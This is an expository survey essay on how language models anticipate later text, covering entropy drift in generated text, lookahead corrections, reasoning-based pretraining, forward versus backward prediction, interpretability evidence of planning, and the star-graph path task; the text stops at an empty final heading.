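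A good pseudorandom number generator produces data with almost no epiplexity and almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy. For example, it might expand a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited computation could try every seed, so it would have at most 128 bits to learn. An efficient predictor loses almost a full bit on each of the million bits, and a moderate amount of lookahead wouldn't help, because there are 2^128 seeds to try. Similarly, a product of two 300-digit primes has about 10^297 candidates for its smaller factor. Each candidate is easy to check, but a predictor that tried a billion of them would still have essentially the same loss.

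Between these extremes, the amount of computation can determine whether explicit simulation is the best method. In an experiment with another automaton, rule 54, one transformer predicted a distant state directly, while another could generate the intermediate states first. With little computation, the direct model did better. As it was given more computation, it learned more structure, presumably the moving patterns that this rule produces and the effects of their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the model that generated intermediate states suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly.

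In this experiment, something like the learned patterns Byrnes imagined worked better with little computation, and something closer to Maxwell's search worked better with more. The result may not carry over to ordinary text, since *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes cases where brute-force simulation is feasible as uncommon. Nobody knows of a short rule that generates the next sentence of a novel, as one does for each new row of the automaton.

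## What lookahead and extra computation add to trained language models

The true distribution P(x | h) for ordinary text is unknown, so researchers can't directly measure how far a language model's forecasts are from it. A model's average log loss on real text is the entropy of the text plus the extra loss from the model's errors, and the total alone isn't enough to determine how large each part is. But researchers can test for properties that an optimal predictor would have. For example, the text it generated would be exactly as hard to predict as the text people write.

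### How uncertainty grows in generated text

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this property on GPT-2 and three other models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They reported their results as perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on a set of New York Times articles. They then had it continue the openings of real texts, sampling each word from its own forecast. After 700 words, the exponential of the entropy of its forecasts was 61.2, so its uncertainty about the next word had risen from 3.17 to 4.11 nats. The other three models also drifted upwards, though one transformer went only from 28.1 to 34.7.

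The drift in GPT-2's generated text doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, since a model's probabilities can be coherent and still imply that its text will become stranger. But the drift shows that GPT-2's forecasts were not optimal, because an optimal predictor's samples would have the same distribution as real text and so could not become harder to predict than real text.

The language models may still have been close to optimal, because a tiny error at each word can cause a large drift in the entropy of generated text. Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with a model that forecasts perfectly except for a small chance, at each word, of breaking down and writing random words from then on. Suppose this chance is 1 in 700 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. On real text, the flaw raises the model's log loss by at most 0.0014 nats per word. When the model generates its own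 text, it has a 63% chance of breaking down by the 700th word. If its entropy started at 3.17 nats, its average entropy at that word would be about 8.0 nats.

Training hardly penalizes such a flaw, because it tests the model's forecasts only on histories that people wrote. When the model generates text, its own odd words become part of the history. It then forecasts from a kind of text that was rare or absent in its training, and its uncertainty grows.

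### A correction that looks one word ahead

Braverman and colleagues proposed a correction that uses lookahead. For each candidate word x, they calculate H(hx), the entropy of the model's forecast for the word after x. If Q stands for the model's forecasts, the corrected probability of x is

Q(x | h) × exp(−a × H(hx)) / Z.

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number a is the same for every word and is chosen to give the lowest log loss on real text. If a is positive, words that lead to more uncertainty lose probability. Suppose a model gives a familiar word a probability of 0.9 and a strange one 0.1, and its entropy for the next word is 3 nats after the familiar word and 6 after the strange one. With a = 0.1, the strange word's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.076.

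Like Maxwell's beam search, this correction can favour words that make the following text easier to predict. But here the data determine whether the correction is needed, how strong it should be, and which direction it should take.

The corrected forecast has a log loss of −log Q(x | h) + a × H(hx) + log Z. At a = 0, the slope of the expected loss with respect to a is

average H(hx) over the authors' words − average H(hx) over the model's words,

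where the model's words are those it would sample after the same real histories. If the model too often picks words that lead to uncertainty, the slope is negative and a small positive a lowers the loss. If the two averages are equal, the slope is zero. The expected loss never curves downwards as a changes, so a = 0 is then the best choice.

An optimal predictor's words have the same distribution as the words in the text it predicts, so the two averages are equal and the best correction is zero. For any other model whose averages differ, Braverman and colleagues proved that the fitted correction lowers the expected log loss. The guaranteed improvement is small. Apart from a minor term, it is ½(d/ln V)², where d is the difference between the averages and V is the vocabulary size. For a difference of 0.5 nats and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that is about 0.001 nats per word.

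They tried the correction on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Its perplexity was 58.3 on real text and 93.1 on its own long continuations. The correction lowered the second figure by almost 20 points, more than half of the gap. Maxwell had wanted to know whether lookahead gives real text a higher probability. Their theorem implies that it does for a model with this kind of error, but they did not report how much the correction lowered the loss on real text, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gain was large enough to matter.

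### Larger models and lower temperatures

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether the drift disappears as models grow. They tested four families of models, with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 texts of each kind for up to 1,024 tokens. They defined a model's calibration error as its average entropy per token in its own text minus its average log loss on human text.

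The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text, while the entropy of their own text kept rising. The calibration error was roughly proportional to a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the articles and stories and about −0.3 for the programs. A model 100 times as large would therefore have about 20% less error on prose and 75% less on code. Newer families improved faster with size, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code, compared with roughly 0 and −0.2 for older families.

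Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between prose and code to the frequency of rare items. In their simplified model, a generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. In prose, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so very many words are rare. More training data makes some of them familiar but also introduces new ones. The code has fewer rare items, so the chance of producing one falls faster as the data grows. The simplified model predicts exponents of 0.089 for the articles, −0.10 for the stories and −0.33 for the programs, fairly close to the measured ones. With only three datasets, the agreement could be partly luck, and Cao and colleagues call for tests on more.

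Developers can suppress the drift by sampling at a lower temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely words. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to between 0.8 and 0.95, the entropy of the generated text fell, but the log loss on human text rose. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had the same two effects, and in the largest tuned models the entropy was too low. A chat system that writes long, coherent answers may therefore predict human text less accurately than the model it came from.

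The absence of drift is also weak evidence of good forecasts. Braverman and colleagues point out that a model does not drift if it ignores the history and always uses each word's overall frequency as its probability. Like the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, this model has the right average uncertainty but ignores nearly all the information that would help it predict.

### Looking ahead to the end of the text

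Lowering the temperature treats each forecast separately, without considering where each word leads. Cao and colleagues asked whether a correction that does consider this could remove the drift without raising the log loss. Their formula makes the corrected probability of x proportional to

Q(x | h)^(1 + α) × exp(−α × F(hx)).

The first factor alone would just change the temperature. F(hx) is the future entropy, the corrected model's total uncertainty about the rest of the text if x comes next. The procedure sets α, which can vary by position, to minimize log loss on human text.

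In Byrnes's example, the predictor gives "pyrite" 60%, with 100 possible articles to follow, and "hematite" 40%, with two. The future entropy is ln 100 = 4.61 nats after "pyrite" and ln 2 = 0.69 nats after "hematite". With α = 1, the formula lowers "pyrite" to 4.3%, the same value that squaring the probabilities of the full texts gave.

If 60% of real documents continue with "pyrite", this correction is a mistake, and fitting α would prevent it. The expected log loss on the word is 0.673 with α = 0, 0.688 with α = 0.1, 0.687 with α = −0.1 and 1.90 with α = 1. If the predictor had given "pyrite" 70% instead, some positive α would have lowered the loss.

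For any optimal predictor, setting α to zero at every position gives the lowest loss. At the last position, α = 0 leaves the forecast at P(x | h), which no other forecast can beat on average. With that forecast unchanged, the same reasoning applies one position earlier, and so on back to the start. But a best α of zero doesn't prove that a predictor is optimal. A model might overrate words like "pyrite" in some texts and underrate them in others, and the best single α for both kinds of text could be close to zero.

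Cao and colleagues proved that their procedure can remove the drift without raising the log loss above the original model's. It works backwards from the last token, where there is no future entropy, so it only has to fit α. It then trains a predictor of the future entropy at that point, moves back one token, and repeats. If these predictors have an average error of at most δ, the remaining calibration error is at most 2δ per token, plus a term for any imprecision in fitting α.

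The theorem assumes that accurate predictors of future entropy can be trained in a reasonable time. Cao and colleagues find this plausible, since neural networks can learn most such functions, but they say it needs testing. They also call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and candidate token. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that means 50 million predictors, each with training data from repeated rollouts. The theorem shows that lookahead could correct the drift without making the forecasts worse, but it gives no estimate of how much they would improve.

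### Imagined futures or added computation

A network can also learn how to use rollouts. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, a small transformer generates five rollouts of five tokens each. Additional layers then take the history and the rollouts as input and forecast the next token. Training on real sequences lets these layers learn which features of the rollouts indicate that the original forecast was wrong.

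One task used 15-digit binary strings and 64 conditions, each involving three positions in the string. Strings that violated fewer conditions were more probable. It is easy to count the conditions a complete string violates, but the exact probability of the next digit depends on every possible completion. Over 50 sets of conditions, an ordinary four-layer transformer averaged a log loss of 0.486 per digit. A model with three ordinary layers and one lookahead layer averaged 0.476, as did an ordinary five-layer transformer. These losses include the entropy of the strings, so by themselves they don't measure how far each model was from the optimum.

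The other two tasks were filling in missing letters, such as completing "d-s--e-a-c-" as "discrepancy", and inflecting words in 52 languages, such as turning "spark" into "sparking". On both tasks, adding one lookahead layer helped about as much as adding two ordinary layers, and sometimes more.

To test whether the content of the rollouts mattered, the experimenters replaced them with almost random strings after training. The models became only slightly worse on the strings of digits and the missing letters, probably because they had learned to use the extra positions for further calculation, whatever the rollouts contained. On inflection, the forecasts became much worse, so the model did depend on the rollouts' content for that task.

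Even the result for inflection doesn't show that imagined futures are better than other uses of the same computation. A model that has learned to rely on good rollouts will do worse when they are replaced with noise, even if a model trained without them could have done equally well. Training a model with random strings in place of rollouts from the start would be a better test. The comparison with ordinary transformers also matched parameter counts but not computation, and the lookahead models ran about 60 times slower.

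The more recent *Thinking into the Future* (2026) replaces the rollouts with internal states. The model stops at selected positions and produces several latent tokens, which are internal predictions of later steps that it never turns into words. These tokens can influence one another in both directions before the model outputs the next visible token. This method worked better than a model that predicts several tokens at once. The result is evidence that revising a forecast before outputting a token helps, but revision also takes additional computation.

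### Reasoning before the next token

Lookahead is one of many things a model can do before it makes a forecast. Quiet-STaR (2024) trained a model to write a short rationale before predicting text, and rewarded rationales that made the following text more probable. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model longer to reason. The model read part of a text, wrote out its reasoning, and then named the next token, earning a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

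One passage of the model's reasoning is about a text on the length of vectors that breaks off after "we can go over some". The passage contains a remark that the text has just explained the formulas, a guess about where the section is going, and a list of words such as "examples", "steps" and "methods". This includes some lookahead, but also recall of common phrases and a summary of the earlier text.

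Dong and colleagues trained and tested the model on competition mathematics. They compared its accuracy with that of the model they had started from, at positions of increasing difficulty:

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct prediction | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

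Without the new training, reasoning made the predictions much worse. The original model had already learned to reason about mathematics problems, but solving a problem is different from predicting how someone else's solution continues. Extra computation helps only if the model can use it for the task. After training, predictions made with reasoning were three to four percentage points more accurate than direct predictions, roughly matching a model with 32 billion parameters.

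The trained model had practised on this kind of text and also reasoned before each guess, so either or both could explain the gain. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same amount of extra training in direct prediction and then measure its accuracy on the same tokens. Dong and colleagues trained a model this way but used it to compare problem solving, where it did much worse.

Accuracy also differs from log loss. A reward for correct guesses encourages the model to name the most probable token every time, which is also the best strategy for the reader who wins $1 for guessing the article. The reward doesn't encourage the model to give the other tokens the right probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can improve a trained model's best guess, but not that it brings the whole forecast closer to P(x | h).

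Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used log loss itself as the basis of the reward. Their model writes a passage of reasoning c and then gives a probability to the real next token. The reward is

log Q(x | h, c) − log Q₀(x | h),

where Q₀ is a slowly updated copy of the model that forecasts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the real token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2 = 0.69. Averaged over real text, the reward equals the amount by which the reasoning model's log loss is lower than the copy's.

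If the copy's forecast Q₀ were optimal, the expected reward could never be positive, and a model could do no better than leave the forecast unchanged. A positive average reward is evidence that the copy's forecasts are not optimal. It doesn't prove that reasoning beats the best direct forecast a network of the same size could make. The method trains only the reasoning and doesn't train the copy to predict well without it, so the copy may be a weak baseline.

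A single passage of reasoning introduces noise, as a single rollout does. Suppose the model gives the real token a probability of 0.2 after one passage and 0.8 after another equally likely one. The average log loss is 0.92, but averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues proved that averaging first never gives a higher loss, so the reward is no larger than what the model could gain from reasoning by averaging over many passages.

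One study compared two ways of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of computation. The new method, which trains the model to reason, used 170 million tokens, while ordinary next-token training used 6 billion, about 35 times as much text. The reasoning-trained model averaged 43.4% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 38.0% for the model trained the ordinary way, so extra training computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

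With reasoning limited to 64 tokens, the average score was 11.5%, far below the 34.2% the model scored before this training. It rose to 42.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens and hardly changed with 4,096.

However, these scores measure how well the models answer questions, not how well they predict ordinary text. Some of the gain may come from practice at writing out solutions, which later training also provides. In a longer run, the reasoning-trained model scored 36.0% and a model with ordinary training on the same tokens scored 30.9%. After both went through the same further training on reasoning problems, they scored 42.5% and 39.9%, so the advantage shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6. Hatamizadeh and colleagues make a good case for the training method, but the comparison doesn't measure how many nats of avoidable loss per token the model's reasoning removes.

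### Predicting text forwards and backwards

These experiments can show that a model's forecasts are suboptimal without requiring the model to reason. One can train two copies of the same network, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one, and compare their losses. If both predictors were optimal, their total losses would be equal, as in the factoring example.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, each written with a two-digit answer. For "3 × 4 = 12", a forward predictor loses ln 9 = 2.20 nats on each factor, because all nine digits are equally likely, and then nothing on the answer. A backward predictor loses 1.91 nats on the final 2 and 1.10 on the 1. Four products equal 12, so it loses 1.39 on the 4, and then nothing on the 3. Both totals are ln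 81, or 4.39 nats, apart from rounding.

In practice, the totals differ. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained transformers with about 405 million parameters on text from the web, using the same data and settings in both directions:

| Language | Forward loss per token | Backward loss per token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.022 |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 0.074 |

The backward loss was higher in all eight languages tested. The difference grew as the passages lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens, and it was much smaller for very small models. Both results suggest that the asymmetry depends on connections across long stretches of text, which small models hardly learn in either direction. Claude Shannon noticed something similar in 1951, when he asked people to guess letters. Guessing backwards seemed much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

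In English, the forward model's loss per token is less than 1% lower than the backward model's, but over 256 tokens the difference totals about 5.6 nats. The forward model therefore typically gives a passage of that length about 280 times as much probability as the backward model does.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) compared forward and backward GPT-2 models of three sizes, trained on two decades of neuroscience papers. The backward models again had higher perplexity, at every size, but they did about as well as the forward models on a multiple-choice test of neuroscience. A model can therefore be measurably worse at prediction without being worse at a task that uses its predictions.

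*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) derives the same equality for text of unlimited length, where forward and backward prediction have the same entropy per token, so any difference in loss must come from the models' errors. In the English experiment, the backward model's error must be at least 0.022 nats per token, because the forward model's error can't be negative. The comparison sets no such minimum for the forward model, whose error could be close to zero, or both models could be about half a nat from the optimum. Even if the losses had been equal, both models could have been equally far from the optimum.

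The difference also measures how much extra computation could improve the backward model. The forward model assigns a probability to every complete passage, so with unlimited computation one could add up those probabilities over all possible beginnings and obtain a backward forecast with the forward model's total loss. In English, this would lower the backward model's loss by 0.022 nats per token without any new data. Like the search for the factors of 8633, the calculation uses predictions in the easy direction to improve those in the hard one. It would take far too long for real passages, and it offers no such gain to a model that already predicts forwards, such as GPT-3.

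## How trained networks anticipate later text within one step

Without written reasoning or outside rollouts, a language model forecasts each token in a single pass through its network. In 2020, Maxwell, Byrnes and nostalgebraist disagreed about whether the network takes later words into account during that pass by searching through continuations. All three could accept that a good forecast of the next word depends on the words after it.

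Maxwell expected training to produce a search procedure because one general procedure could serve many kinds of writing and would take fewer parameters than a separate trick for each. nostalgebraist doubted that a network would develop a predictor with a separate search on top, and Byrnes thought that networks instead anticipated later text through concepts spanning many tokens. Byrnes suggested that GPT compares several possibilities at once, such as whether a sentence will become a question or a story will end happily, and predicts the next word based on the likeliest ones. He asked Maxwell whether that would count as mesa-optimization. Maxwell replied that it was a matter of degree, and that he cared more about whether the same machinery could also compare possibilities in other domains.

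A network anticipates later text if it represents a later word or idea and this representation affects the words leading up to that word or idea. A network searches if it computes several continuations, compares their outcomes, and bases its forecast on the comparison. A network could anticipate without searching, and it could do both and still forecast badly.

### The article before the noun

Another participant in the discussion soon tested Byrnes's example of "a" and "an" on GPT-3, concluded that the model probably did look ahead, and later posted a revised version with tighter logic. But a model's output alone can't show how it chose the article. A model that had only learned to predict "an" after a mention of financial records would do as well as one that had first arrived at "accountant".

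In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, inputs such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To see what the models computed, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate part of each layer's calculation. Transcoders do this with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and they activated other features that made "an" more likely.

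A model can represent a later word without using it to predict the next one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but it doesn't need to know the city to predict "is". Hanna and Ameisen therefore call this planning only if the representation causes the model to produce both the later word and earlier words that prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model's features for an upcoming noun affect its choice of article by changing those features. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features to zero, and where it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied them by five. The first change made the right article less likely and the second made it more likely, though almost only where the right article was "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't make the right article more likely. They also considered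 whether the network's direction for "accountant" might resemble its direction for "an". When they kept all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so the noun influences the article largely through intermediate features.

The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. On a similar task, smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but didn't use that number when choosing the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". A program that asked these models for the number before the verb should improve their forecast of the verb, which couldn't happen with an optimal predictor.

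Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn such planning late because training rewards it only weakly. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. The failure increases the loss on only one token.

### Rhymes

A study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used an example similar to Maxwell's poem about cheese. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features that represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Injecting a representation of "green" made the model end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

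The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, and "a powerful" leads up to a habit. The planned rhyme had therefore partly determined the words before it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. They tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "pain" into a rhyme with "sick", for example, they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single position, the end of the first line, and let the model write the second. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without the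 intervention.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the second line prepared for the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply the missing word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line. When the second line had been written under the intervention, the models produced the new rhyme at a similar rate. In one example, Gemma2 9B changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

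Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters, though weaker in the smaller ones. Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious about rhymes. Their largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of its couplets exactly, but it usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end caused the network to retrieve the sound of the first line's ending. Changing the rhyme features altered both the last word and the words before it. But under the same intervention, the altered earlier words made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

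*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign of intermediate planning when Gemma-2-2B completed a rhyme, and described the model as improvising. On programming problems, the paper reports that the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that an automatic rule had identified as rhyme features, and the rule missed many. Maar and colleagues shifted everything that differed on average between two rhymes, so their intervention may have affected more of the plan. But the last two or three words of a line could account for much of Maar and colleagues' result, because a line that stops after "in the" can easily continue with "night". Hanna and Ameisen found such local features in some couplets, where a feature for "night"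 became active before the model wrote "in the night".

There is therefore good evidence that models anticipate text a few words ahead. Maar and colleagues also found this with articles. In all 23 models, an intervention that changed the expected answer from "eye" to "heart" also shifted probability from "an" towards "a". This shift can occur even in a small model whose most probable article is always "a". The evidence that models plan a whole line of verse around its rhyme is weaker.

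### Features computed for later use

A transformer can also reuse calculations it made at one token when it predicts later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why these calculations might help later. In pre-caching, the network computes features because they are likely to help with later tokens, even though they don't help with the present one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that are best for the present token also happen to be useful for later ones.

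The features for "accountant" could be breadcrumbs, because they help predict "an" immediately and then help predict the noun. Representing "Austin" at "Texas" would be pre-caching if it did not help predict "is" and was useful only for later text.

When a model makes an error at the tenth token, ordinary training adjusts the calculations at that position and at the nine earlier positions whose results it used. The model can therefore learn pre-caching, which means computing something at one token because it will help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustments to earlier positions, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier results, but training never changes a calculation for the benefit of a later token. If it predicts much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching was important to the ordinary model's accuracy.

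The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the network receives a random number x. With probability p, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers; otherwise, it must repeat the current number. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network. Computing one at each position and adding them up later is much easier, even though the current number's sine doesn't help with the current answer.

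The ordinary network learned to compute sines before they were needed. With p = 1, its error was 0.0074, compared with 1.26 for the myopic network, which was no better than always answering zero. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine, but the ordinary network still computed it. Its error, scaled for how rarely the sum was needed, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network.

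On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch:

| Model | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's earlier results | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's loss by 94% as much. Most of the information a small model needs from earlier positions is therefore available without those positions specially preparing it. The third row measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the present one. When a separate model handled the preparation, leaving the first model to predict only the present token, the first model's loss fell by only 0.02 nats.

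Wu and colleagues then retrained the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that pre-caching mattered more in larger ones. These models had already been trained normally, so part of the difference between sizes may reflect how hard it is to undo what a large model has learned. Still, the trend agrees with what Hanna and Ameisen later found for articles.

### Anticipation without continuations

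A predictor can take the whole future into account without working through any continuation. Suppose a machine has two hidden states. It prints 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise prints 0. After each symbol, it changes state with probability 0.1.

An observer who thinks both states equally likely gives 1 a probability of 0.6. If she sees a 1, Bayes' rule raises her probability for state A to 0.75, and the chance that the state then changes lowers it to 0.70. Her next forecast for 1 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If she sees a 0 instead, her probability for state A falls to 0.20 after both steps, and her next forecast for 1 is 0.42.

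Her probability for state A is her belief state, and it contains everything the past symbols reveal about the future ones. She should make the same forecasts after two histories exactly when they leave her with the same belief. A predictor that failed to distinguish histories leading to different beliefs would eventually give the wrong probabilities, so optimal prediction requires a belief state or an equivalent.

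A transformer can reread the whole history at each step, so it doesn't have to store a belief state between steps. It needs only enough information to forecast one symbol at a time. It was therefore not obvious in advance that Shai and colleagues would find belief states inside transformers, including distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol. These distinctions would count as pre-caching if the network computes them only because they matter later.

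The observer makes optimal forecasts by combining her previous belief with the latest symbol, without listing possible sequences. So a network doesn't need to search through continuations to take later text into account, at least when the source has few hidden states. For real text, the hidden facts include who is writing, what the passage is about and whether a familiar idiom has begun. A network can only approximate beliefs about all of these, but the concepts Byrnes describes, which extend over many tokens, look like parts of such an approximation.

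### A path the network fails to find

Some forecasts have no quick update available and require a chain of calculations. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple task of this kind using star-shaped graphs, which have several arms leading out from a central node. The model receives the edges in random order, the central node, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

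Suppose a graph has the edges 8–2, 7–3, 9–4, 5–8, 3–9 and 7–5, the centre is 7 and the goal is 2. The first step from 7 is to either 3 or 5. Working backwards from the goal, 2 comes after 8, 8 comes after 5, and 5 comes after 7, so the correct path is 7, 5, 8, 2. Once the model has written 5, it can find each remaining node by looking up a single edge.

In training, the model always receives the correct earlier nodes. It quickly learns to predict 8 after 5 from the edge 5–8, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Since the cheat predicts the later nodes, the model no longer learns from them to work backwards from the goal. Only the first node requires that, and training on that one node doesn't reward a partly correct method, because a mistake in any step back usually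 makes the answer wrong.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same size. They also tried two other ways of training. In one, which they call teacherless, they replaced the earlier nodes with a dummy symbol so that the model couldn't look up the next edge. In the other, the model wrote the path in reverse, starting from the goal. The results for GPT-2 Large, counting the centre and the goal in the length of a path, were:

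| Graph | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

After ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. It fitted the training graphs perfectly, except those with 20 arms, which it struggled to fit. Mamba, which has a different design from a transformer, failed in the same way. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node, GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the graph with 20 arms, where its accuracy at this was 0.0%.

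The history determines the first node, so an optimal predictor would have a log loss of zero. Spreading the probability evenly over five arms gives a loss of 1.61 nats. This gap comes from the solution that training found, since GPT-2 Large learned the teacherless version of the same graphs, where it had to choose the first node before writing anything.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's results suggest that a procedure added after training could rescue such a model, although they write that none could. A program could start one rollout at each neighbour of the centre and keep the rollout that ends at the goal. On every graph but the one with 20 arms, the model follows almost any arm correctly, so this would nearly always find the right path. The program can check each rollout because the prompt contains the goal, just as candidate factors of 8633 can be checked by multiplying them.

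It is uncertain whether anything similar happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it does in stories, where an author may have to settle a later revelation before writing the conflict it explains. A model could learn to predict the revelation from the earlier events without learning how the author prepared for it. They didn't test models larger than GPT-2 Large.

### Two explanations and a new architecture

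Some researchers concluded from the path task that planning needs a different kind of network. In the talk *Belief state transformers*, John Langford (2025) of Microsoft Research described a network that combines two transformers. The first reads the beginning of a text forwards, and the second reads its end backwards. The network uses both outputs to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. It trains on every pairing of a beginning with an end, so a text of N tokens provides roughly N² training examples instead of N. In the path task, predicting the token before the end would directly train the network to step back from the goal.

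According to Langford, the forward transformer's output provably converges to a compact belief state, which contains everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest. Shai and colleagues found such information in ordinary transformers, but ordinary training does not guarantee that a single compact output will contain all of it.

Langford's team tested the new network on filling the gap between the beginning and end of children's stories. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new network's versions about three times as often as those of an ordinary transformer. Both systems generated candidates with beam search. The ordinary model ranked them by the same probabilities that had generated them, which Langford compares to grading one's own work. The new network could instead rank them by how well the known ending followed from each. This is good evidence for the ranking method, but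 the task differs from next-step prediction because the ending is already known.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary transformers can learn the path task after all, at least on small graphs. In a version close to the original, they failed even with nine nodes. Several small changes to the training made them succeed:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes;
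- placing the goal at a random point along an arm instead of always at its end;
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees, then testing on stars.

Nearly all of these keep next-token prediction and supply the model with earlier tokens from the correct answer.

Frydenlund attributes the original failure to a lack of easier versions of the problem. If the goal is sometimes only two steps from the centre, the model can learn to step back once, then extend this to goals three and four steps away. In the original task, the goal is always at full distance, so the model must learn the whole chain at once. Results from training on arms of different lengths support this explanation over Bachmann and Nagarajan's. The model can still predict every later node by looking up one edge, but it learns the task anyway, so the cheat alone can't be what prevents learning.

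Bachmann and Nagarajan's results fit this account. When they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which removed any opportunity to cheat, it still chose at random. They took this to support their view that the cheat reduces the task to one hard token. Frydenlund adds a reason why that token is hard.

Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the model had to start by listing the first and last node of every arm, and it solved the task in 4 of 80 trials. It learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but usually failed to match a first node with the last node of the same arm. Matching them requires following an arm to its end but not choosing between arms, so the hard part seems to be tracing an arm internally.

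This account of the star graphs is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why the model can't learn the full chain directly. None of the methods worked reliably as the graphs grew, and the largest had only a few arms with at most 15 nodes each. Calling the missing skill planning or tracing makes little difference to the quality of the forecast. In either case, a network can fit its training data and still make predictions far from P(x | h) on new examples from the same source.

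### Signs of an internal search

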